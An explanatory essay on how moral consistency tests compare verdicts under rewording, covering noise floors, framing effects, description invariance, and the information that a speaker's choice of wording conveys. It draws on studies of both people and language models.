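# Irrelevant Framing and Morally Relevant Context in Tests of Moral Consistency

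## What a moral consistency test compares

A moral consistency test checks whether a respondent judges similar cases the same way. The tester presents a short moral case, asks for a verdict, changes something in the case or in how the question is asked, and asks again. If the verdict changes but nothing morally important did, the tester counts a fault. Psychologists have run such tests on people for decades, and computer scientists now run them on large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

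*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) notes that people increasingly discuss personal and moral decisions with chatbots and that many report following the advice, though in its experiment neither AI nor human advice changed incentivised behaviour. Moral judgments may be easier to change than behaviour. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people talked briefly with a chatbot set up to shift their moral judgments, and the shift was still present two weeks later. It therefore matters whether a chatbot's verdict depends on the facts of a case or on how the case is worded.

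### The parts of a test

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), for example, tested four language models on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Each post served as a vignette, a short written case on which a respondent gives a verdict. The models had to choose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post gives too little information to decide.

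Another model then rewrote each post in eleven ways. Each rewrite is a perturbation, a controlled change to a vignette or to the way the tester asks the question. Some were trivial, such as adding a sentence saying the weather had been unusually warm for the season. Others retold the story in the third person, or added a remark in which the narrator took the blame or refused it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked every model about each original post three times and took the most common answer as the reference verdict. They asked once about each altered version and recorded a flip when the new verdict differed from the reference. The flip rate is the share of cases that flip.

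In one post, a man wrote that his girlfriend suffers severe anxiety after caffeine. When she asked him to make her a cup of Earl Grey, he asked if she was sure and gently tried to talk her out of it, and she felt judged. Three of the four models found no one at fault in the original post. The perturbation kept his conduct towards her the same but replaced his closing question, whether he had been wrong to challenge her, with a statement that he did not think he had done anything wrong. Three of the four models blamed him in this version.

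### The noise floor

Some verdicts would have changed without any perturbation, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently. People waver too. The noise floor is the rate at which a respondent's verdict changes when the tester repeats the same question. A flip rate of 10 per cent is alarming if the noise floor is 1 per cent, but almost uninformative if the noise floor is also 10 per cent.

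When van Nuenen and Sachdeva repeated the unaltered posts, GPT-4.1 gave three identical verdicts on 96.1 per cent of them and DeepSeek V3 on 86.6 per cent. Across the four models, 8.3 per cent of posts drew mixed verdicts. Small surface edits, such as adding the weather sentence, changed the verdict in 7.5 per cent of cases, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude is largely within the noise.

That conclusion somewhat favours the models, because the two percentages measure different things. The 8.3 per cent counts posts where any one of three answers disagrees with the others, whereas the flip rate counts posts where a single new answer disagrees with the majority of three, which happens less often by chance. For a model whose answers vary between just two verdicts, repetition alone would produce a flip rate between one third and two thirds of the three-run figure, or roughly 3 to 5.5 per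 cent here. The surface edits may therefore have had a small effect of their own.

People's baseline rate of inconsistency in moral judgments is higher than one might expect. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which an agent could cause one death to save five others. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not", then rated it again six to eight days later with only the characters' names changed. Depending on the dilemma, between 8 and 20 per cent of them crossed from one side of the midpoint to the other, with an average of 14 per cent. Some of those reversals may have been considered changes of mind, because participants had about a week to think.

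How often people change their answer to a repeated moral question depends a great deal on the case. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, three of the repeated pairs were easy. One paired a patient who had waited seven years with a morbidly obese patient who had waited one year and stood to gain the same number of years of life. Participants gave their usual answer about 99 per cent of the time on the easy pairs, but only 86 to 88 per cent of the time on the controversial pairs, where participants disagreed with one another.

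Those figures need converting before they can be compared with a flip rate. Someone who picks one patient on 86 occasions out of 100 and the other patient on the other 14 will give conflicting answers on about 24 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of occasions (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). So if a fifth of a person's verdicts on hard cases change after a rewording, the rewording may not be the cause.

Some tests measure how often a model chooses each option over many trials instead of counting individual flips. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) did this in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, and estimated the noise by running every unaltered prompt a second time. Choice rates differed by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points between the two runs, compared with average shifts of 12 to 18 points when the prompt included a short cue favouring one side. Changes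 in individual answers can cancel out in a choice rate, so noise measured this way will usually look smaller than noise measured from single verdicts.

A tester can also remove the noise by calculation. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave a model five paraphrases of the same scenario 100 times each and measured how much the five choice rates varied. The rates would vary somewhat by chance even if wording had no effect, just as the number of heads would vary across five runs of 100 coin tosses. If the model chooses an option with probability *p* and the tester asks *n* times, the variance expected from chance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 100, the standard deviation is five percentage points. Libert and colleagues estimate the effect of the wording by subtracting the chance variance from the observed variance and setting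 any negative result to zero.

### Framing effects

The best-known perturbations change only the description. A framing effect is a change in judgment or choice caused by redescribing the same options or events. Many decision researchers treat it as a failure of rationality because it violates description invariance, the norm that equivalent descriptions should receive the same evaluation. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) dispute this view in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, but they group the standard experiments under the usual two headings.

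In attribute framing, a tester asks people to evaluate something after describing one of its attributes in either positive or negative terms. McKenzie and colleagues reproduce a typical vignette about a new treatment for a rare disease that can be fatal. One group reads that 85% of patients given the treatment survive at least five years, and another reads that 15% die within five years. People who read about survival typically rate the treatment more highly, although each figure implies the other.

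In risky-choice framing, the tester offers a certain option and a gamble, and describes the outcomes of both as either gains or losses. The standard example is the disease problem from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), which was given to university students in a classroom questionnaire. In the problem, the United States is preparing for an outbreak of an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and officials must choose between two programmes whose consequences are known exactly. One group of 152 students chose between programmes A and B, while a separate group of 155 read the same opening and chose between C and D.

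| Frame | Programme | Stated consequence | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | A | 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| Lives saved | B | 1/3 probability that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 probability that none will | 28% |
| Lives lost | C | 400 people will die | 22% |
| Lives lost | D | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 probability that all 600 will | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 people are saved, 400 die, so Tversky and Kahneman treat A and C as one programme described in two ways, and likewise B and D. The gamble also saves 200 people on average, a third of 600, so it differs from the certain option in risk but not in the expected number of survivors. Yet a large majority of students chose the certain option when they read about lives saved, and a similarly large majority chose the gamble when they read about deaths.

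Tversky and Kahneman propose that the reversal occurs because people judge gains and losses from a neutral reference point, and each further life adds less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the sure option. Likewise, 400 deaths feel more than two thirds as bad as 600, which favours the gamble. The wording changes the reference point, since readers tend to start from everyone dead when they see "saved" and from everyone alive when they see "die".

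The gap of 50 percentage points is far larger than chance would produce. If two groups of this size answered the same question, the difference between them would have a standard error of about six points. But no student saw both versions, so the experiment did not show any individual changing their answer. If a single population with these preferences had answered both problems, anywhere from 50 to 94 per cent of its members could have switched between the sure option and the gamble. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparing separate groups, as all earlier research on moral framing had done, cannot by itself accurately estimate how far framing changes people's moral judgments. A test that gives both versions to the same respondent can, provided that the tester also knows how often this respondent would have changed the answer anyway.

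### Two ways to fail

In the disease problem, the tester intends the two versions to be the same in every morally relevant way. Many other tests change the wording or details of a scenario in ways that might be morally relevant, in which case a different judgment may be correct.

If a man lies to his wife about his plans for the evening, changing the day of the lie from Monday to Tuesday makes no moral difference, but adding that he is lying because he is arranging a surprise party for her usually does. Both contrasts come from UAB Reporter (2026), which describes work on moral testing by the philosopher Joshua May with researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities.

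Suppose three respondents all condemn the original lie. Anna excuses it when it is told on a Tuesday but condemns it when it serves the party. Ben condemns the Tuesday lie and excuses the one that serves the party. Clara condemns both. Anna and Ben each flip on one of the two perturbations, so each has a flip rate of 50 per cent, although Ben judged both changes sensibly and Anna got both wrong. Clara's flip rate is zero, the best possible score if the tester rewards only stability, but she overlooked the one fact that should have changed her mind. Anna reacted to a difference that doesn't matter, and both she and Clara ignored one that does. The flip rate alone does not show that only Ben responded correctly to both changes.

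In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's test, adding a sentence about the weather flipped 8.1 per cent of verdicts, and adding a sentence such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" flipped 12.1 per cent. For the weather sentence, any flips beyond the noise are errors. But a narrator who admits to a habit has given the judge some evidence about how much blame to assign, and a careful judge might revise some verdicts because of it. Whether 12.1 per cent is too many or too few depends on how many of the posts deserved a new verdict, which the flip rate does not measure. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that changes of this sort may be reasonable responses to added information, and they analyse them separately, but their overall flip rate for changes to the text, 12.4 per cent, combines both kinds.

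A lower flip rate does not guarantee better judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model changed its verdict in 14.3 per cent of ambiguous moral cases when the options appeared in reverse order. Training cut this rate to 6.6 per cent, but the model still sided with whoever was telling the story almost as often as before.

Libert and colleagues ask that verdicts stay the same while a situation's morally relevant features stay the same, and that they be able to change when those features do. To test either requirement, a tester must decide which features of the case are relevant before asking any questions.

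## Description invariance and the argument for it

Description invariance is the norm that equivalent descriptions should receive the same evaluation. It is based on the idea that changing only the wording of a case seems to leave its relevant features unchanged. A tester who counts a changed verdict after a rewording as a fault relies on this norm, so the criticism is only as strong as the argument for the norm.

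### From unstated assumption to explicit norm

Decision theorists relied on description invariance for decades without stating it. Their standard theories consist of axioms, basic rules that a rational person's preferences must obey. Transitivity, for example, requires that anyone who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefer A to C. Grüne-Yanoff (2016), in *Framing*, points out that the classic theories, including those of von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944) and Savage (1954), contain no explicit axiom that people's choices in the usual framing experiments would violate.

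They did not need one, because they represent a gamble as a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. "A 1/3 probability that all 600 will be saved" and "a 1/3 probability that nobody will die" yield the same set, so these theories cannot represent a preference that depends on the wording.

The economist Kenneth Arrow made the assumption explicit in 1982 and called it extensionality. He wrote that a person's choice should depend on the set of available options, not on how anyone describes it. He took the term from logic, where extensionality allows one expression to replace another that is true in exactly the same circumstances. For example, "the glass is half full" can replace "the glass is half empty."

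In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman ordered four principles of rational choice by how hard each is to reject, and ranked description invariance highest. Many theorists had already abandoned cancellation, the rule that a chooser should ignore any circumstance in which all the options turn out the same, and transitivity was open to question. Invariance seemed essential to them, as did dominance, the rule that people should take an option that is better in one possible circumstance and at least as good in every other.

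Tversky and Kahneman also showed that people can choose a worse option overall when they evaluate choices as presented. They asked 150 people to make two choices at once. In one, 84 per cent chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000. In the other, 87 per cent chose a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, the two popular options give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The two unpopular options give a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. Yet 73 per cent of people chose the worse pair and only 3 per cent the better one. When the pairs were presented already added up, people always chose the better one.

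Anyone who prefers more money to less has made an error here, but the disease problem contains no such loss. Choosing the sure programme when reading about lives saved is not an error on its own, nor is choosing the gamble when reading about deaths. If making both choices is irrational, the reason must be something other than dominance.

Many researchers have thought that description invariance is enough. They often call it "normatively unassailable", a phrase that McKenzie and colleagues trace to *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990). That paper is mainly about a companion norm, procedure invariance, which requires different ways of asking for a preference, such as choosing between two bets or pricing each, to produce the same ranking.

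### The argument in three premises

McKenzie and colleagues identify two assumptions behind description invariance, one about information and one about preferences. With the more obvious requirement that the options stay the same, they give an argument with three premises:

1. The two descriptions concern the same options.
2. The wording gives the chooser no information relevant to the choice.
3. The chooser's preferences are complete, so one option is generally best.

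Therefore, if the chooser picks different options under the two descriptions, at least one of the choices was worse than the alternative.

Suppose a woman picks the sure programme when she reads about lives saved and the gamble when she reads about deaths. By the first premise, she faced the same two programmes each time. By the second, she knew the same relevant facts about them, so whichever programme served her values better the first time also did so the second time, provided her values had not changed. By the third, one of the programmes did serve her values better, so she rejected the better programme on one of the two occasions.

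The argument shows that one of her choices was bad without showing which one, and this makes it useful to experimenters. McKenzie and colleagues observe that a researcher rarely knows which option is best for somebody else but can easily see whether two choices agree. If the argument also works for moral verdicts, a tester can find a fault in them without first settling whether it is right to gamble with 600 lives.

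Without the first premise, the two answers may be answers to different questions, as with the lie told for a surprise party. It is harder to judge whether two questions are the same when people understand a phrase differently. If some readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, they are considering a different programme from the one the experimenter had in mind.

The second premise is needed because two people can face the same options with different evidence about them. A doctor who says that 85% of patients survive, rather than that 15% die, may be hinting that the treatment compares well with the alternatives. A patient who responds to the hint is using evidence. In a moral case such as van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tea example, a judge might likewise learn something about the man from his closing words.

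Researchers can usually tell by inspection whether two descriptions are logically equivalent, meaning that each entails the other. Sher and McKenzie argue in the encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* that finding out whether the descriptions also convey the same information requires studying how people choose their words in ordinary conversation. Most framing researchers skipped that step and assumed that logically equivalent descriptions convey the same information.

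The third premise rules out the possibility that neither option is better. Preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, the person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Adding a dollar to one side is enough to break exact indifference, so ties between complicated options should be rare, and someone whose preferences are both complete and transitive will nearly always have a single best option. But if a person's values leave two options unranked, the wording can change which one they choose without ever leading them to a worse one.

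McKenzie and colleagues add in a footnote that a tie can also arise by design, as in the disease problem, the most famous in the field. Someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors is indifferent between the two programmes and may pick either under any wording. So even if that person's preferences are complete, their answers to the disease problem cannot show that they chose badly.

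### What the chooser has to know

The first two premises look different to someone who does not know everything. In *Description invariance*, Fisher (2023) works through the difference by stating the principle five times, each time fixing a fault in the previous version.

Fisher starts with a perfectly rational and omniscient chooser, who always evaluates an object the same way however it is described. Cicero and Tully, for example, are two names for one Roman orator. Someone who knows this, and everything else about him, learns nothing from which name a speaker uses. Anyone who rated Cicero's oratory above Tully's would hold conflicting attitudes to the same man, and she argues that such a person would be incapable of many ordinary decisions.

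A history student might admire Cicero's speeches against Catiline and think little of many of Tully's legal defences, without realising that Cicero and Tully are the same man. His ratings are coherent given what he believes. Fisher therefore adds an exception for people who do not know that the two descriptions refer to the same thing.

That exception excuses too much. Suppose a customer tries on several dresses, the last of which is yellow and, unknown to her, made by Givenchy, a brand she considers prestigious. Her personal shopper then asks about the fit of either "the yellow one" or "the Givenchy one". If she would rate the fit higher on hearing the brand, she is being a snob, because she has just had the dress on and learns nothing more about the fit from the name. Yet the exception would excuse her, because she did not know that the yellow dress was the Givenchy dress.

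Fisher's repair lets ignorance count only when it bears on the evaluation. The person must think the descriptions might refer to different things with different properties, and those properties, if real, must justify different evaluations. The student meets this condition because a better set of speeches justifies a higher rating. The customer does not meet it, but that depends on the fitting, since a customer choosing from a catalogue might reasonably expect a Givenchy dress to be better cut.

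Fisher next revises the principle to account for interpretation. In earlier experiments that Fisher cites, people rated a basketball player more highly when they read that he "made 40% of his shots" than when they read that he "missed 60%". Some may have read each figure as a minimum, even though they know that 40 and 60 add up to 100, and a player who made at least 40% could be better than one who missed at least 60%. Fisher therefore adds the condition that people know, when they judge, that the descriptions as they interpret them refer to the same object.

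Fisher's last revision of the principle deals with readers who take both figures as exact. Speakers tend to say "made" when a player does well compared with others, so the word is some evidence about whether 40% is a good score. It is unclear whether the principle already allows for this. If being better than average is part of the player's performance, the two descriptions may convey different performances. If it is part of the background, they convey the same performance against different backgrounds, and a reader who responds to the wording violates the principle. Fisher avoids having to decide by adding a parallel exception for context. It allows people to evaluate the same object differently if they do not know that its context is the same under both descriptions, think it might differ, and would be justified in responding to the difference.

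These exceptions spell out the argument's first two premises for a chooser with limited knowledge, but none concerns the third. A person who has no ranking between two options and lets the wording decide violates even Fisher's final version of the principle, although on McKenzie and colleagues' account neither choice need be a mistake. Fisher allows that the principle may need further refinement, for instance to cover people who fail to work out everything that follows from their beliefs. Someone who makes an arithmetic error when converting a dose from grams to milligrams may still have coherent preferences.

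The refined principle is more defensible than the simple one but much harder to test. To establish a violation, an experimenter has to find out how each participant understood the words and what they inferred about the background. Fisher accepts this and asks experimenters to rule out explanations that don't involve irrationality before they claim to have found it.

### The reflection test

In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) required preferences to stay the same across two descriptions that people would recognise as equivalent if they saw them together. Grüne-Yanoff asks in reply who must recognise the equivalence, the experimenter or the decision maker, and under what conditions.

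In a passage from 2000 that Fisher quotes, Kahneman answered that the decision maker should judge, "after due consideration of both problems", whether they differ enough to justify different choices. Under this reflection test, an experimenter shows a person both versions and asks whether they call for the same answer, rather than ruling on whether they are truly equivalent. If the person says yes but earlier gave different answers, they have been incoherent by their own standard, but if they say no, there is no violation.

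The reflection test measures whether people live up to their own view of which differences matter, so it can pass people whose view is wrong. Suppose Fisher's dress customer thinks it over and still maintains that a Givenchy label improves the fit of a dress she has already tried on. She passes the reflection test but still violates Fisher's principle. Similarly, a respondent in a moral test would pass if they still insisted, after reflection, that a lie is worse on a Monday.

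Because Kahneman made the chooser the judge, what choosers say matters. He and Tversky confidently reported that people who saw their own conflicting answers were typically puzzled, still felt drawn to both, and wished to be consistent. McKenzie and colleagues object that Kahneman and Tversky supported this claim only with anecdotes and published no figures.

### Whether people accept the norm

The conference paper *True and Pseudo Framing Effects* notes that the term "framing effect" presupposes that people would agree the two versions are equivalent. Frisch tested this in two experiments published in 1993. She had people answer both versions of the disease problem, then asked those who switched whether the versions should be treated alike. According to McKenzie and colleagues, 69 per cent said yes in the first experiment and 47 per cent in the second. So about a third to a half of the people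 who showed the effect did not regard it as an error.

McKenzie and colleagues ran three further experiments in which they also gave people arguments for and against the norm. The idea, which goes back to Slovic and Tversky, is that the better people understand a truly rational principle, the more readily they should accept it.

In the first experiment, a doctor could tell a patient either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. A pie chart showed that the two statements were equivalent. Just over half of participants thought it would be in the patient's best interest to be influenced by the doctor's choice of words. It made no significant difference whether they first read an argument for invariance, an argument that wording carries information, both arguments or neither.

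The second experiment used ground beef labelled "85% lean" or "15% fat". Participants saw both labels and rated how lean the beef was compared with other ground beef on the market, and 45 per cent gave the two labels different ratings. When the experimenters put the labels side by side and offered a chance to revise, only 15 per cent of participants changed anything. Therefore, at least two thirds of those who had rated the labels differently kept their ratings.

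Participants also rated how reasonable it was to answer differently, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. The average was 4.7, slightly on the unreasonable side, but it was 6.4 among those who had shown the effect and 3.3 among those who had not. After everyone read arguments on both sides, the average rose to 5.4, so acceptance of the norm fell slightly. Only 2 per cent changed their ratings of the beef.

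These two experiments are weaker evidence against the norm than they appear. A doctor's wording may well reveal the doctor's opinion, and a label that advertises leanness may suggest that the beef is lean by market standards, which is what participants had to rate. Someone who defends responding differently to the two descriptions in these cases may be denying only the second premise, and could still agree that equivalent descriptions deserve the same response when the wording reveals nothing.

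The third experiment comes closer to testing the norm itself, because nobody has clearly shown what a speaker would reveal by describing both disease programmes in terms of deaths. Participants read both versions of a slightly modified disease problem, one after the other. The sure option was chosen by 71 per cent when the outcomes were described as lives saved and 55 per cent when they were described as deaths, and about 20 per cent of participants switched in the way the framing effect predicts.

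Participants rated answering the two versions differently at 0.4 on average, on a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable). Those who had shown the effect averaged 1.3 and the others 0.1. The argument against invariance this time was that a hard problem can reasonably be seen from more than one perspective, but neither this argument nor the one in favour changed the ratings noticeably. McKenzie and colleagues report results only for the 53 per cent of participants who passed a comprehension question about the arguments. An average so close to the midpoint shows division or doubt more than rejection of the norm, and people who have just given two different answers have a motive to call doing so reasonable.

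Experiments on other rules of choice suggest that people often want to be consistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people whether they wanted choices between gambles made for them according to each of six rules, including transitivity and dominance. About 85 per cent accepted each rule. Only about 10 per cent accepted deliberately perverse opposites, so participants were not just agreeing to whatever they were offered. When people's own choices then broke a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases, gave up the rule in 13 per cent, and left the conflict unresolved in 37 per cent.

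The six rules did not include description invariance. The closest was consistency, which requires someone who chooses one gamble over another to do so every time. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it by repeating two questions word for word later in the session. People who had accepted the rule and then broken it changed their choices to follow it in 79 per cent of cases, and nobody gave up the rule. This result is compatible with the beef experiment if people accept that the same question deserves the same answer but disagree about whether rewording changes the question.

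Two later papers make that result less secure. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the experiment and ran a replication with 451 people. They confirmed that people say they want to follow the rules, but found evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, neither of which was consistency. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) used a modified design and found that acceptance of the rules ranged from about 40 per cent to above 80 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the violations that had a clear interpretation were intentional.

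Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, came closer to a reflection test. They gave students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, presenting the same choice in different formats. One pair of screens showed two investments first as gambles in several stages and then as single gambles with the same overall chances. When a student's answers differed, they showed the student both together and asked whether it made sense to choose differently.

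The 237 students who attended two sessions revised 46.0 per cent of their inconsistent pairs of answers. They revised only 1.9 per cent of the pairs that were already consistent, which Benjamin and colleagues included to see how often people change an answer merely because they are invited to. By the end of the second session, the share of possible inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent. But a student who sees two conflicting answers side by side may take the question as a hint that something is wrong, and revisions to the consistent pairs cannot measure that pressure. Converting a gamble in stages into a single gamble also takes calculation, so some revisions may have corrected arithmetic.

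### Judging two versions together

All these studies ask people to review their answers while looking at both versions or both choices. Fisher argues that this is a different task from the original. Someone who reads only that a player made 40% of his shots has to evaluate the player, while someone who also reads that he missed 60% has to compare the two descriptions and decide whether the difference matters.

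Comparing the two descriptions, rather than rating one alone, could change how a reader interprets them. Alone, "made 40%" may naturally suggest at least 40%. Next to "missed 60%", it is more natural to read both figures as exact and as describing one performance. The reader then says that the two versions deserve the same rating, and anyone applying the reflection test would fault the earlier ratings because of an interpretation the reader did not have when giving them.

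Framing studies contain little sign that people notice such a shift and mention it, as one might expect them to. Fisher replies that people may not know how they interpreted a phrase a few minutes earlier. Their two ratings could then look inconsistent even to them, although each was reasonable when they gave it. She concedes that this is speculative and needs evidence. It also makes her proposal hard to refute by asking people, since it would not count against the proposal if they reported no change of interpretation.

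Her objection weakens the evidence on both sides. If a judgment made with both versions in view has no authority over a judgment made with one, then the 69 per cent of Frisch's participants who said the versions should be treated alike did not show that their original responses were mistaken, and the participants who defended their different ratings of the beef did not show that those ratings were justified. An experimenter could avoid this problem by asking participants, before they see the second version, whether 40% is exact or a minimum and whether it is a good score for a professional. If two groups gave the same answers and still rated the player differently, misreading and inference about the background would become much less plausible explanations.

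## What a speaker's choice of wording reveals

The second premise of the argument for description invariance is that the chooser learns nothing relevant from the wording. This is doubtful when a doctor can say either that 85% of patients survive or that 15% die, because a patient may learn something from the doctor's choice. The premise is partly a claim about how people talk, so experiments can test it.

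### Logical and information equivalence

In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006), the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued that framing researchers had relied on logical equivalence when they needed information equivalence. Two descriptions are information equivalent if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the judgment from a speaker's choice between them.

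The doctor's two sentences are logically equivalent because each entails the other. But if doctors tend to say "85% survive" about treatments that do better than usual, a patient who knows this can infer from the wording how the treatment is likely to compare with others, so the sentences are not information equivalent. Information leakage is what a listener can infer about the background from a speaker's choice of wording.

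Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing effects and rationality* that participants in an experiment can learn different things from logically equivalent statements. They accept that if two statements entail each other, whatever follows from one also follows from the other, so a person who knows either should reach the same conclusions. But they deny that this reasoning applies to experiments. Participants learn that 85% survive because somebody tells them, so they also know which words the speaker used. "The doctor said that 85% survive" does not entail "the doctor said that 15% die".

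Every statement has endless logical equivalents. A cup that is a quarter full is also three-quarters empty, and twice as full as a cup that is an eighth full. Hardly anyone would use the last description without a special reason, and a listener would wonder what that reason was. Sher and McKenzie therefore narrow description invariance so that only information-equivalent descriptions have to lead to the same decision.

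### A worked example

Suppose a patient knows that 85% of people survive a new treatment but doesn't know whether that is better than the standard treatment, and so assigns a probability of 0.5 that it is. Doctors know whether it is better, and this affects how they describe it. The figures are invented.

| | Doctor says "85% survive" | Doctor says "15% die" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this wording if the new treatment is better | 0.8 | 0.2 |
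| Probability of this wording if it is not better | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Patient's belief that it is better, after hearing this wording | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence. The probability that the treatment is better and the doctor says "85% survive" is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The probability that it is not better and the doctor says the same thing is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. So the patient will hear "85% survive" with probability 0.6, and the treatment is better in two thirds of those cases. For "15% die", the corresponding probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3, so the treatment is better in only a quarter of the cases where the patient hears it. Hearing "15% die" changes the patient's belief more because doctors in this example say it less often.

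If the doctor instead tosses a coin to decide which sentence to say, each wording has a probability of 0.5 whether or not the treatment is better, so the patient's belief stays at 0.5 and description invariance applies again. It also applies to a patient who already knows the standard treatment's survival rate and so has nothing to infer about it.

The example also shows how large a reasonable framing effect can be. Suppose the patient would rate the treatment 8 out of 10 if it were better than the standard one, and 4 if it were not. Weighting these ratings by the patient's beliefs gives 6.7 after "85% survive" and 5 after "15% die". The leak justifies a gap of 1.7 points, so a patient whose ratings differ by 3 points is overreacting. Sher and McKenzie claim only that leakage justifies the direction of the usual effect. A study that finds higher ratings after the positive wording does not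 show that the size of the effect is justified.

### The speaker's reference point

The example depends on doctors having such habits and on patients knowing about them. In experiments published in 2003, McKenzie and Nelson looked for both. Participants who had to describe a cup with water at the halfway mark were more likely to call it "half empty" if it had started full than if it had started empty. Other participants read someone else's description and guessed the cup's earlier state. They were more likely to guess that it had been full if the speaker had called it half empty.

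Speakers in these studies seem to compare the amount with a reference point, such as the earlier, expected or usual level, and to name whichever quantity is above it. Listeners drew a stronger conclusion from "half empty" than from "half full". McKenzie and colleagues think this is appropriate, because people normally describe containers by how full they are, and a departure from the normal wording is more informative. Readers also applied the rule to medicine, and were more likely to infer that an old treatment had a lower survival rate when the new one was described as having "50% survival" than when it was described as having "50% mortality".

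Sher and McKenzie asked participants to roll a six-sided die six times and describe the outcome. Some had a die with one black side and five white sides, so they would expect about one black result. Others had a die with five black sides and one white side, so they would expect about five. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice to make unexpected results more common. When black and white each came up three times, 83 per cent of participants whose die had one black side reported the number of black results, compared with 36 per cent of those whose die had five.

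Those percentages allow a rough estimate of how much a listener could learn. Suppose a listener thinks the two dice equally likely and hears that black came up three times out of six. The probability that the die has only one black side should rise from 0.5 to 0.70, which is 0.83/(0.83 + 0.36). If the speaker reports three whites instead, the probability should fall to 0.21. The wording leaks about as much information here as in the invented medical example.

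People answering a questionnaire about wording might guess what the experimenter is looking for. To avoid this, Sher and McKenzie gave participants one full cup and one empty cup and asked them, as a supposed warm-up, to pour water from one into the other and set out either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". After pouring, both cups held the same amount, so either would do. But participants set out the cup that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one. The result also held for quarters and three-quarters, and nothing in participants' answers to a later questionnaire suggested that they knew the experiment's purpose.

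### The speaker's attitude

Wording can also reveal whether the speaker approves. In a 1989 study by Duchon, Dunegan and Barton, participants played supervisors who had to set a research team's budget. They gave more money to a team described as having 30 successful projects out of 50 than to one described as having 20 unsuccessful projects out of 50.

Sher and McKenzie studied how speakers choose their wording. Their participants read about either an extremely impressive team, whose members led their fields and took on very difficult projects, or an utterly incompetent one. Both teams had the same success rate. Participants then described the team to an imaginary supervisor by circling words and filling in blanks. One sentence made them choose between reporting the number of successes and the number of failures. They were much more likely to report successes if they had read about the impressive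 team than if they had read about the incompetent one.

A reference point does not easily explain this result. The impressive team was more skilled but also attempted harder work, so participants had no obvious number of successes to expect. Sher and McKenzie suggest that speakers mention whatever stands out to them, so a supervisor who hears about successes can take the wording as an implied recommendation. Their two teams were extremely different, however, and a speaker with only a mild opinion may reveal much less of it.

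The same could happen in a moral case. A witness who says a man kept eight of his ten promises probably thinks better of him than a witness who says he broke two. If the witness knows the man well, a judge has some reason to be more lenient after the first description, even though both descriptions imply he kept the same number of promises.

### Defaults as recommendations

A default is the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing. People choose an option more often when it is the default, even though the available options are the same. But people can interpret someone's choice of default, so their response to it may not be another inconsistency, though many researchers treat it as one.

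*Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports four experiments on organ donation and saving for retirement. Some participants played policymakers who had to decide whether people would be organ donors unless they opted out, or non-donors unless they opted in. Participants who were willing to donate their own organs, and who thought others ought to, were more likely to make donation the default. Other participants learned which default the policymakers had chosen, and were more likely to infer that the policymakers supported donation when donation was the default.

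McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein conclude that default effects occur partly because a default reveals the policymaker's attitude. Some people may also stay with a default without inferring anything from it, because they never get round to changing it.

*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a preregistered replication with 602 people in the United States, again found that people read defaults as endorsements. The replication added a condition in which policymakers set no default. Participants still drew conclusions about the policymakers' attitudes, and they saw having no default as closer to a default of not enrolling than to a default of enrolling. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that leaving out the default makes a presentation neutral.

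### Whether the inference causes the framing effect

The evidence so far shows that speakers leak information through their choice of words and that listeners pick it up. But this may not be why listeners rate things more highly after a positive description. A common alternative explanation is that "lean" has more pleasant associations than "fat", and the pleasant feeling carries over to the beef.

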